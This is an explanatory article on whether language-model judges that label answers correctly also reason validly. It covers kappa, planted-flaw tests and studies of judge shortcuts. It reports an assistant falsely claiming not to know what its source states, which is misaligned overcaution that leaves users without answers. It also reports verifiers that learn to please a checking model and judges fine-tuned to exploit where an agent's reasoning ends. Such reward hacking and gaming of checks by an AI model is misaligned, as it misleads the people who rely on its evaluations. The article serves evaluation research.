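# Do language-model judges that label answers correctly also reason validly?

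## What is a language-model judge, and what would it mean for it to reason validly?

A language-model judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used to evaluate work such as an exam answer, a mathematical proof, a computer program or a transcript of what another model did. The judge returns a verdict, such as "correct", "flawed" or "A is better", and usually a rationale, which is a few sentences of explanation. Researchers mostly test judges by comparing their verdicts with reference labels from experts or automatic checkers. The share that match is the judge's label accuracy. This measure ignores the rationale, so a judge that rejects a faulty proof because it found the gap scores the same as one that rejects the proof without finding it.

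Zheng, Chiang and colleagues named the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They counted the judge's explanations as one of the method's two main benefits, but also found that GPT-4 misgraded basic maths problems it could solve when asked separately.

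### What goes in, what comes out, and who uses it

According to *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), language-model judges commonly either score one item or compare two. To score one item, the judge receives the question, a single response and some criteria. In a template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge rates the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, filling in one field with step-by-step reasoning and then another with a whole number. The scale can be much coarser. For example, a judge of proofs may have only "correct" and "flawed" to choose from.

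To compare two responses, the judge receives them with the question and names the better one or, in some versions, declares a tie. Either format can include a reference answer, which helps when the judge may not know the subject. On a small set of maths comparisons, Zheng and colleagues cut GPT-4's failures from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20 by supplying one. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a case in which the same model judged the same content differently when the requested output format changed.

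One early and still common use of language-model judges is to rank chatbots on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) lists two more. Judges serve as reward models in training, where another model learns to raise the score they give it, and as verifiers that pick the best of several candidate answers.

Judges also inform decisions about releasing models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses an automated behavioral audit to compare the new model's misaligned behavior with that of its predecessors. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of the method as it stood in April 2026, describes an investigator model that probes the target model in simulated scenarios and a separate judge model that scores the target's behavior. Each target goes through 2,300 sessions and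 gets scores on roughly 30 dimensions.

Language-model judges can monitor a product after its release. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 judges that monitor the output of MagicSchool, a suite of AI tools for schools. At first, only 0.6% of their flags pointed to a real failure, and analysts had to sort through the rest. The team then retuned the judges, which raised the share to 49%. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that many organisations now use such judges and that Google has set out a method for auditing them. An automated audit is a review in which a model, rather than a person, decides what passes.

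### Correct, valid, faithful, plausible

A small item is enough to separate four properties that people often run together. A shop sells notebooks at £4 each and takes £6 off any order of ten or more. Maya buys 12 and pays with a £50 note. How much change does she get? The judge has to mark this solution:

1. 12 × 4 = 48
2. 12 is more than ten, so the discount applies
3. 48 − 6 = 44
4. 50 − 44 = 6

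Line 3 is wrong because 48 − 6 is 42, and Maya should get £8. The correct verdict is therefore "flawed", whatever rationale the judge gives. A rationale is *valid* if its premises are true of the item and it supports the verdict. It is *faithful* if it describes what produced the verdict. It is *plausible* if it sounds reasonable to a reader, so plausibility depends partly on the reader.

The solution also leaves out the pound signs. Suppose one judge checks the subtraction, while another learned in training to fail any solution to a money problem that lacks currency signs. Both return "flawed". Here are some rationales they might give.

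| Rationale | What produced the verdict | Valid? | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Line 3 is wrong. 48 − 6 is 42, so the change is £8." | Checking the subtraction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Line 3 is wrong. 48 − 6 is 42, so the change is £8." | The missing pound signs | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The amounts have no pound signs, so the answer is wrong." | The missing pound signs | No | Yes | No |
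| "The £6 should come off each notebook, not off the order." | The missing pound signs | No | No | Yes, to a hurried reader |

Every verdict in the table is correct, so label accuracy is 100%. The two invalid rationales fail in different ways. The pound signs are missing, but that doesn't make the arithmetic wrong. The complaint about the discount would support the verdict if it were true, but the shop's offer is £6 off the order. A judge could also spot the slip in line 3 and then pass the solution because the slip is small. Its premise would be true, but it wouldn't support the verdict.

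Reading the rationales is enough to identify the two invalid ones. It does not help with a judge that reacts to pound signs but writes about line 3, because a judge that did the subtraction would write the same words.

The contrast between faithful and plausible explanations comes from research on interpreting models, and *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) credits it to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) concludes that a fluent rationale shows only that a model can write rationales, not that it has found the source of a decision. Papers disagree about how often models' explanations are faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls their faithfulness questionable, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that they help predict what a model will do. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025)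 use "faithfulness" to mean validity in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, where a proof checker is faithful if the errors it lists really exist.

The pound-sign habit is invented, but researchers have found models that do rely on the wrong parts of an item. Zhang (2024), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment*, measured how phrases in a legal case, alone and in combination, raised or lowered a model's score for a given judgment. In one case, the right judgment for a man named Andy was "Assault", because he had chased someone with an axe. The model's score for "Assault" depended on the axe, but also on the word "morning" and on the fact that a different man, Bob, had hit someone with a shovel.

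Zhang counted more than half of these influences as clearly unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the judgment. The models were small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the count depends on how legal experts and volunteers sorted the phrases. Some of that sorting is debatable, such as marking "had an argument" as irrelevant to an assault, but the influence of Bob's shovel is harder to defend.

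### How luck produces correct verdicts

Even a judge with no bad habits can be right for no good reason, because it can guess. Suppose a judge labels 100 items, half of them sound and half flawed. On 60 of them, it either finds the flaw or confirms that there is none. On the other 40, it flips a coin and gets about 20 right. It therefore scores about 80%, but about 20 of its 80 correct verdicts, or a quarter, are guesses.

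More generally, if the judge settles a share *k* of the items and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. Lucky verdicts make up (1 − *k*)/2 of all items, which equals the error rate, 1 − *a*, so such a judge gives one lucky verdict for every wrong one. At 90% accuracy, one correct verdict in nine is a guess; at 70%, three in seven are; and at 60%, two in three are.

Showing a judge each pair of answers twice, in both orders, filters out some lucky guesses. Tan and colleagues did this with 350 pairs of answers to hard questions, each with one right answer and one wrong. If the judge preferred A in one order and B in the other, they marked it wrong, reasoning that it was guessing or couldn't tell the answers apart. In the example above, if the 40 guesses were independent coin flips, only about 10 would be right both times. The score would fall to about 70%, and one in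 seven correct verdicts would still be luck.

Swapping the order of the answers does not help with a consistent habit, such as preferring the longer answer, because a judge with that habit picks the same answer in either order. *The Stability Trap* (2026) tested judges that audit whether AI systems follow their instructions and found that very stable verdicts can hide fragile reasoning.

Training on labels alone doesn't remove the problem either, because it also rewards labels that are correct by luck. Shao and colleagues encountered this when they trained a model to check proofs. Their verifier listed the problems in a proof and then graded it 0, 0.5 or 1, and its reward was 1 minus the distance between its grade and an expert's. If the expert gave a proof 0, a verifier that also gave 0 received the full reward, even if every problem it listed was imaginary.

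To fix this, they trained a second model on experts' ratings of the verifier's analyses to check whether the listed problems existed and justified the grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of the grades did not change. The same checking model produced the quality scores and supplied the reward, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that this model rates highly. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) ties the reward more directly to human work by comparing the errors a verifier reports with an expert's annotation of the proof. It uses the result both to test verifiers and to train them.

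### Right conclusions from wrong premises

People who build verifiers already treat a correct label with an incorrect or incomplete explanation as an error in its own right. *ScalePRM* (2025) includes a prompt for reviewing a maths verifier's work that lists this error as "wrong reasoning", alongside missed errors and false alarms.

A finer taxonomy comes from law. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) gave models 175 multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure, along with the relevant rules, and examined every step of the answers. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but the structure carries over to judging, since the chosen option corresponds to the verdict and the steps before it correspond to the rationale.

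They name three kinds of flawed response that still choose the right option. In a *right conclusion from false premises*, at least one step misreads the law, gets a fact wrong or is irrelevant. The notebook judge with the imaginary discount rule makes this mistake. In a *right conclusion from incomplete premises*, the steps are true but don't justify the conclusion, as when a judge writes only that the final answer is wrong. In a *right conclusion with hallucinated content*, the model picks the right letter but misstates what that option says. The nearest equivalent for a judge would be to return "flawed" but quote a line that isn't in the solution.

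Human annotators read 120 of these chains of reasoning, 30 from each of four models. The models chose the right option 48 times, but 13 of those chains had a defect. Nine had false premises, one had incomplete premises and three had hallucinated content. Mistral-7B, the weakest model, had defects in five of its eight chains that reached the right answer, while GPT-4-turbo had a defect in one of its 17.

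Mishra and colleagues used an automatic evaluator built on GPT-4o for the full set of questions. GPT-4o chose the right option 73.7% of the time but produced a reasoning chain with no errors only 44.5% of the time, so about two in five of its right answers had flawed reasoning behind them. The share was about the same for GPT-4-turbo, which is hard to reconcile with the one in 17 that human annotators had found. The human sample was small, but the evaluator had also marked as flawed four of the 16 GPT-4-turbo conclusions that the annotators considered clean, so its estimates of flawed reasoning are probably too high.

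Whether a premise is false can be a judgement call, more so in law than in subtraction. In one of the paper's examples, a woman named Marla has gone to Denver for a two-year course and may or may not stay. The law treats her as domiciled in Colorado because she has no definite plan to leave, and the model reached that conclusion. The evaluator marked this as a right conclusion from false premises because one step had called her intentions "somewhat ambiguous", but the paper's own explanation of the case also refers to "her ambiguous plans".

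*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* found a similar gap in visual puzzles, where a separate model scored the reasoning without regard to the answer. In 38% of 480 evaluations, the quality of the reasoning didn't match the correctness of the answer. That figure counts both right answers from bad reasoning and wrong answers from good reasoning, so it doesn't show how often bad reasoning led to a right answer.

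### Two tests

Labels alone don't show which kind of correct verdict a judge is giving. One test is *explanation recovery*, in which researchers put a known error into an item and count how often the judge identifies that error when its verdict is right. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) and *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) give no credit for a complaint about something else. The other test is *transformation consistency*, in which researchers change the item in a controlled way and check whether the verdict changes when it should and otherwise stays the same. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does this by inverting some responses and only rewording others.

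In the notebook example, someone could correct lines 3 and 4 but still leave out the pound signs. The judge that checks the subtraction should then return "correct", while the one that reacts to the missing pound signs will still return "flawed", however well it wrote about line 3 the first time.

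## What can a high accuracy score hide?

When the reference labels come from people, papers often call label accuracy "agreement" or "exact match". How good a score of 85% is depends on what a judge could score without looking at the items.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose a judge marks 200 proofs, of which 165 are sound and 35 are flawed. It passes 15 of the flawed proofs and fails 15 of the sound ones, so 170 of its 200 verdicts are correct and its accuracy is 85%. A judge that passed every proof without reading it would score 82.5%.

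Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. *AdversaBench* (2026) explains that *p*ₑ is calculated as if the two sides voted independently but kept their own rates for each label. In the example, both would say "sound" on 82.5% × 82.5% of the proofs, or 68%, and both would say "flawed" on 17.5% × 17.5%, or 3%. The expected agreement is therefore 71%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48.

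A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This judge's kappa is a little under 0.5, a fairer measure than accuracy for a judge that caught only 20 of the 35 flawed proofs. The judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0.

With two evenly split labels, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the accuracy. The earlier coin-flipping judge had an accuracy of 80%, so its kappa is 0.6, which is the share of items it settled without guessing. But kappa, like accuracy, is calculated from the labels without the rationale, so it would not expose the judge that reacts to missing pound signs. That judge's verdicts on the notebook problem were all correct, and if that continued on a mixed set of items, its kappa would be 1.

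Kappa is also hard to interpret when nearly every item has the same label. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agent runs contain a violation, and a judge flags 10 other runs. It agrees with the reference on 98% of the runs, but chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa is −0.01. If five of its flags had been correct, kappa would be about 0.5.

As a judge of coding agents in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash had high raw agreement with human annotators on two rare kinds of violation, but its kappas were only −0.01 and −0.02, compared with 0.85 on another kind. The paper attributes the low scores to the kappa statistic. But a judge that misses every rare violation should score near zero, so the low scores may still reflect a real failure. A better reason to doubt them is that they depend on a handful of items. Very skewed verdicts cause the same problem in *The Stability Trap*.

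For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa and reports raw agreement along with two alternatives to kappa. One of them, PABAK, equals 2*p*ₒ − 1 when there are two labels, where *p*ₒ is the raw agreement. In the example with 1,000 runs, a judge that never flagged anything would score 0.98. When flaws are rare, it is more useful to know how many the judge caught and how many of its flags were false.

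### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used three benchmarks of paired answers. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled with experts' preferences, including ties. JudgeBench is the set of 350 pairs from Tan and colleagues, each with one right and one wrong answer. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one answer marked as better.

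Each judge went through up to three protocols:

- **Agreement:** the judge gives one verdict per item, which the researchers compare with the reference label.
- **Consistency:** the judge sees the same pairs three to five times, in both orders, which shows whether its verdicts are stable.
- **Bias audit:** the judge again sees both orders, and the researchers check whether it favours a position or the longer answer.

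Accuracy was higher than kappa for every judge on every benchmark, by an average of 39 percentage points on MT-Bench, 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and conclude that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48.

Those are the same two numbers as in the proof example, but chance agreement there was 71%. Norman and colleagues put it at about a third on MT-Bench, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their reported kappa probably differs because their accuracy figure leaves out the items that people called ties, while their kappa includes them.

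In the original MT-Bench results, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time with ties excluded. Chance agreement was 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.70. With ties included, agreement was 66% and chance agreement was 33%, which gives a kappa of 0.49. Much of the gap on MT-Bench therefore seems to come from ties rather than lucky guesses.

On the other two benchmarks, the gap between accuracy and kappa is close to the judges' average error rate, which was 21% on JudgeBench and 9% on RewardBench. This is expected, because accuracy minus kappa equals the error rate when two labels are evenly split. The drop from accuracy to kappa therefore adds little to what accuracy already showed, and the differences between benchmarks are more informative.

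| Judge | MT-Bench accuracy | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench accuracy | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 0.29 |

Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by less than one point of accuracy on MT-Bench but by 30 points on JudgeBench. Llama's rank by kappa drops from fifth to twentieth. A judge can match people's preferences about as well as the best models do and still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

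A judge can also give stable verdicts and still be biased by the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench (0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time), but also the strongest position bias of the 21 judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with about 2% of JudgeBench pairs for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Length hardly mattered, as no judge's verdicts had a correlation above 0.011 with the difference in length between the answers.

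Only the study's swaps of answer order give evidence about why a judge chose an answer. When a judge compares a right answer with a wrong one and reverses its choice after the swap, one of its two verdicts is correct, but the judge reached it because of the answer's position. The study gives no such evidence about pairs where the judge chose the same answer in both orders.

Norman and colleagues kept the judges' written reasoning but scored only the verdicts. They recommend running five checks before deploying a judge, none of which involves reading its written reasoning. They also switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models may judge better in normal use.

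### High accuracy without checking

A judge can also beat chance easily without doing the task if something else in the data correlates with the labels. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports a clear case in failure attribution, where a judge reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. This looks harder than answering "correct" or "flawed". In one run, an agent searching for a book notes at step 7 that a drawer is empty. At step 8, it states that the book "has been accounted for" and sets off to put it away. To confirm that step 8 is wrong, the judge has to compare it with the earlier steps.

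The run comes from Who&When Pro, a benchmark of agent runs with planted errors. Xu and Gao used its 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. Each run has 30 steps. To plant an error, the benchmark's builders added an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then let the run continue. The log includes the agent's reasoning up to that step, but only actions and observations after it. The last step with reasoning is therefore the faulty one in 310 of the 311 runs, so a rule that always picks that step is right 99.7% of the time, regardless of the reasoning's content.

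GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of the runs when working zero-shot, with instructions but no training on the task. Xu and Gao then fine-tuned two smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, by training them further on the benchmark's labels. They did this twice for each model, and all four resulting judges scored at least 99.7% on tasks not seen in training, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-1.5B had scored 5.5%.

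To find out what the new judges had learned, Xu and Gao used a control called "Task continued". Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote a one-sentence purpose for each action after the error, and they put these sentences into the 6,540 empty reasoning fields. They didn't change the original text or move the faulty step, but the reasoning now runs to step 30. A judge that finds the error by comparing steps should give the same answer as before.

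| Judge | Original runs | Task continued |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned, first run | 100.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned, second run | 99.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, first run | 99.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, second run | 99.7% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, zero-shot | 57.2% | 48.2% |

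The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1 lost 4 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Xu and Gao did not run this control on o3.

To test whether the added sentences were simply distracting, Xu and Gao gave the same altered runs to a simple classifier that scores the words of each step separately and so cannot tell where the reasoning stops. It lost 9 points, far fewer than the fine-tuned judges. They also added one bland sentence to every step after the error. The second 1.5B judge lost 59 points, but it lost none when the same sentence was added to every step before the error instead. The second 8B judge lost only about one point from the bland sentence after the error, so the effect varied a lot between judges.

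It isn't clear exactly how the fine-tuned judges used the stopping point. If they had picked the last step with reasoning, their answers should have moved to step 30, but at most 8% did. All the answers that became wrong moved to steps after the error, mostly towards the end of the run.

The accuracy of the 1.5B judges fell to about 1% or 2%, so they are unlikely to have been checking steps against each other. The 8B judges are harder to assess. Their accuracy also fell, but it stayed well above the 47% that the same model scored before fine-tuning, so they had learned something besides the stopping point.

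A high score may not come from checking the reasoning, because the planted errors also have recognisable wording. When Xu and Gao trained the word classifier on some tasks and tested it on others, it found the faulty step in all 311 runs. It gave high weights to common words such as "already", "so" and "now". It also found 95% of the faulty steps in runs of smolagents, another system in the benchmark, where the reasoning almost always continues to the end.

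The zero-shot judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, behaved differently. They had correctly picked the old stopping point 361 times, and none of those answers moved to step 30. When Xu and Gao removed the agent's reasoning, both judges' accuracy fell to 15%. Rewording the reasoning at the faulty step barely changed accuracy. These judges seem to depend on the content of the agent's reasoning, not on where it ends or how it is phrased.

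Even so, that doesn't show that the judges compare steps. Xu and Gao acknowledge that some mistakes may be obvious from the faulty step alone. The benchmark can't show whether the judges do this either, because the word classifier gets every run right, so no run requires a comparison.

On AFTraj, another failure-attribution benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a word classifier that saw only one turn at a time each located 82 of 163 failures, but they had only 36 in common. The classifier was right on 66% of planted errors and GPT-4.1 on 48%. On failures that agents had produced on their own, GPT-4.1 was right 55% of the time and the classifier 20%. They tied overall because the benchmark has about two planted errors for every natural one. The type of task may account for part of the difference, since all the coding failures were planted. Still, a judge chosen for its accuracy on planted errors could do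 badly on real failures.

### Does the verdict follow from the judge's own scores?

Accuracy, kappa and the controls above use only the judge's final answer. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined the judge's scores on separate criteria. They studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult chatbot queries. Their judges compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. If the judge bases its verdict on these criteria, the five scores should predict the verdict.

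Feuer and colleagues turned each judgment into numbers from 1 to 5 and fitted this equation:

*o* = β₀ + β₁*f*₁ + β₂*f*₂ + β₃*f*₃ + β₄*f*₄ + β₅*f*₅ + ε

Here *o* is the overall score, each *f* is the score on one criterion, each β from β₁ to β₅ is the weight the fit gives to a criterion, and ε is the remainder. R² is the share of the variation in overall scores that the five criteria explain. A second fit adds squares and products of the scores, in case the criteria combine in a more complicated way. The judge's *schematic adherence* is the higher of the two R² values.

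| Judge | Variation in the overall score left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

A judge might rate answer A higher on correctness and equal on everything else, then prefer B overall. Its stated grounds would not support its verdict, so the rationale would be invalid even if B is better. Frequent cases like this would lower schematic adherence, but so would some less troubling behavior. Judges were told to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject at hand, and a single set of weights for all questions can't capture that. The software also recorded "no preference" when it could not extract a judge's answer, which adds noise. The unexplained share may therefore overstate how often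 judges departed from their own assessments. The judges are also old and mostly small, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

High schematic adherence shows that a judge's criterion scores support its verdict, but not that the judge used them to reach the verdict or that they are true of the answer. The judges gave all six scores in one response, so a judge could pick a favourite first and fill in the criteria to match. A judge could also rate an invalid proof as correct and complete, prefer it for those reasons, and still be consistent with its own scores.

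Feuer and colleagues also found that the problem is hidden once the benchmark turns verdicts into a ranking, using a rating system like the one in chess. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of variation that the criteria explained rose from 74% to almost 100%. The researchers argue that the conversion hides real uncertainty. Some of the rise may be ordinary averaging, since errors in individual verdicts tend to cancel out over hundreds of questions. Either way, the ranking looks orderly even though the criteria leave about a quarter of the variation in the underlying verdicts unexplained.

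## How do you test whether a judge found the actual flaw?

Testing whether a judge found the actual flaw requires knowing what the flaw is. When mistakes occur naturally, an expert has to find and describe each one, and may miss some. Researchers often avoid this work by inserting flaws themselves.

### Planting a flaw and scoring the answer

The method has five steps, shown here with the notebook problem.

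1. Start with sound work, such as a solution that correctly gives Maya £8 in change.
2. Plant one flaw and record its place and type. Here, someone changes 42 to 44 in line 3 and records "line 3, subtraction error".
3. Verify that the flaw is real and that the item has no others.
4. Give the item to the judge without the record, and collect the verdict and rationale.
5. Compare the verdict with the label, and the rationale with the record.

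The error in line 3 also changes line 4, where 50 − 44 = 6 is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. A judge that flags only line 4 has detected the wrong answer but not its cause, so researchers have to decide beforehand whether flagging a knock-on error counts. They also have to stop the judge from listing every possible error, because a long enough list will include the right one. Asking for one line number and one type of error prevents this and lets a program do the scoring. A free-text rationale can contain more, but a person or another model then has to decide whether it describes the planted flaw, and can get that wrong.

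The test also needs items with no flaw, since a judge that rejects everything will reject every flawed item.

Suppose a judge sees *N* flawed items and gives the correct verdict on *C* of them. On *S* of those, it also identifies the planted flaw. Then:

Label accuracy = *C* / *N*

Explanation recovery = *S* / *C*

Supported-correct rate = *S* / *N* = label accuracy × explanation recovery

A sound item has no flaw to name, so including it in the supported-correct rate means deciding what counts as a good reason for passing it. It is simpler to calculate the rate only on flawed items and report false alarms on sound items separately.

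Explanation recovery ignores the items that the judge got wrong, so it can flatter a judge that is rarely right. Here are two invented judges, each with 100 flawed items:

| Judge | Flawed items rejected | Planted flaw identified | Explanation recovery | Supported-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 9 | 90% | 9% |
| Thorough | 80 | 64 | 80% | 64% |

The cautious judge has the higher explanation recovery because it objects only to the most obvious flaws, which are also the easiest to explain. It passes the other 90 flawed items. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* scores rationales only where the verdict is correct, so its rationale scores should be reported with the judge's accuracy.

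*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing hardware designs written as code. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in 41% of all faulty designs, which is its supported-correct rate. Its explanation recovery was therefore about 55% (41/74).

The coin-flipping judge from earlier settled 60 of 100 items and guessed the rest. If its lucky guesses never come with the right explanation, its accuracy is 80%, its explanation recovery is 75%, and its supported-correct rate is 60%, the share of items it settled.

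### How RankJudge builds its test

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to conversations between a user and an AI assistant. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same source, taken from machine-learning papers, biomedical research or companies' annual reports. In one conversation, the assistant makes one mistake in a single turn (one user message and the reply). The other conversation should have no clear flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote both and was told to include one of seven failure types in the flawed one.

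| Failure type | What the assistant does | Pairs generated | Pairs in the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Conflicts with its own earlier, correct reply | 132 | 88 |
| Evasion | Talks around the main point without the details the user needs | 165 | 108 |
| Disorganised answer | Buries the main point in a muddled reply | 174 | 30 |
| Fabricated answer | Invents an answer that the source doesn't contain | 180 | 104 |
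| Forgotten instruction | Breaks a rule that the user set earlier | 147 | 79 |
| Missed clarification | Picks one reading of an ambiguous question instead of asking | 231 | 103 |
| Unnecessary refusal | Claims not to know something that the source states | 171 | 140 |

If a pair were made the easier way, by copying a good conversation and adding a flaw to one reply, a judge could find the flaw by looking for the only difference between the two texts. If the two conversations were unrelated and only the flawed one included a question that the source doesn't cover, a judge could pick it out by that question alone.

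Tang and colleagues therefore generated the conversations separately but put the assistant under the same pressure in both. When the flaw is a fabricated answer, the user in each conversation asks something the source doesn't cover, and one assistant invents a reply while the other admits it doesn't know. The flawed reply has to match the others in tone and length. The researchers chose at random which conversation to call A.

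GPT-5.5 then checked the pairs in three layers. It knew the intended answer, which made its task easier than the judges' task.

- **Coherence:** the verifier checks the plans for the two conversations, for example whether this kind of user would ask a question that could bring out the flaw. This removed 6 of the 1,200 pairs.
- **Adherence:** the verifier checks whether the finished conversations followed their plans, with the flaw in the intended turn and no other flawed turn in that conversation. This removed 163 pairs.
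- **Grounding:** the verifier splits the replies into separate factual claims and checks that the source supports each one, skipping the flawed reply. This removed 210 pairs.

Of the 821 remaining pairs, Tang and colleagues dropped 118 on which the judges' results were unanimous, 17 that human reviewers had found faulty, and the 34 that were hardest for the judges. The final set has 652 pairs.

Pairs with a disorganised answer passed the adherence check least often, at only 44 of 174. Such an answer has correct facts in a bad order. The verifier found no flaw if GPT-5.5 shuffled the facts too little, but when it shuffled them too much, GPT-5.5 tended to drop or distort one, which created a different flaw.

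The checks can miss flaws in the better conversation, which is supposed to have none. The verifier confirms that this conversation shows the good behavior opposite to the planted flaw and that each claim has factual support. In a pair about fabricated answers, the better conversation could therefore still contain a muddled or evasive reply, which neither check specifically looks for.

### What guessing would earn

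Each judge receives the two conversations and definitions of the seven failure types, and is told that the worse conversation has exactly one problematic reply. It writes an analysis, then names that reply, the failure type and the better conversation. It earns credit only if all three are right. Since every pair contains a flaw, the share of pairs on which it earns credit is a supported-correct rate.

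Someone who guesses the verdict alone is right half the time. For a conversation with *R* turns, the chance of guessing all three parts is:

1/2 × 1/*R* × 1/7 = 1/(14*R*)

When the conversations have three turns, as in the example that Tang and colleagues print in full, a random guess has a 1 in 42 chance of earning credit, or 2.4%. With five turns the chance is 1.4%. A guesser who always names unnecessary refusal, the most common type of flaw at 21% of the final pairs, would reach 3.6% with three turns. A judge that can tell which of two three-turn conversations is worse, but not why, would earn credit on 1 pair in 21, or about 5%.

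Luck therefore explains very little of a high score on this test. But the format still helps the judge, because it provides a list of possible flaws and a guarantee that there is exactly one to find, neither of which a judge would have in ordinary use.

### How 21 judges did

Tang and colleagues rank the judges with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each attempt as a match between a judge and a pair of conversations. The judge wins if it gets full credit, and otherwise the pair wins. If θⱼ is the strength of the judge and θ_q is the difficulty of the pair, the judge's chance of winning is:

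*P* = θⱼ / (θⱼ + θ_q)

They convert these strengths to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Because judges and pairs share the scale, the gap between their ratings predicts how often a judge should earn full credit on a pair. The table uses the median ratings for missed clarifications (1525, the hardest type) and unnecessary refusals (849, tied for easiest).

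| Judge | Rating | Implied chance, missed clarification | Implied chance, unnecessary refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 92% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | 88% | over 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1706 | 74% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 48% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1342 | 26% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 867 | 2% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 1% | 38% |

The best judges nearly always identify the flaw, even when the type is hard. The weakest do no better than random guessing on missed clarifications because they label far too many flaws as evasion. The most extreme judge chose evasion 41.6 percentage points more often than it occurred. Evasion makes up about 17% of the final pairs, so that judge chose it about 59% of the time. A judge that always answered "evasion" would do worse than random guessing on missed clarifications, since a random guess is sometimes right.

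Gemini 3.1 Pro's share for each type was within 2 points of the true share. This is evidence that the seven types don't overlap, but it isn't the proof Tang and colleagues take it to be, because a judge could confuse two types equally often in both directions and still get the totals right.

The low rating of Claude Opus 4.7 surprised them, since it was Anthropic's headline model at the time. They studied its mistakes and wrote four new prompts:

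- The first gave hints about types that are easy to confuse.
- The second made the judge compare two or three candidate types before choosing.
- The third added explicit decision rules.
- The fourth required answers to five diagnostic questions before the comparison.

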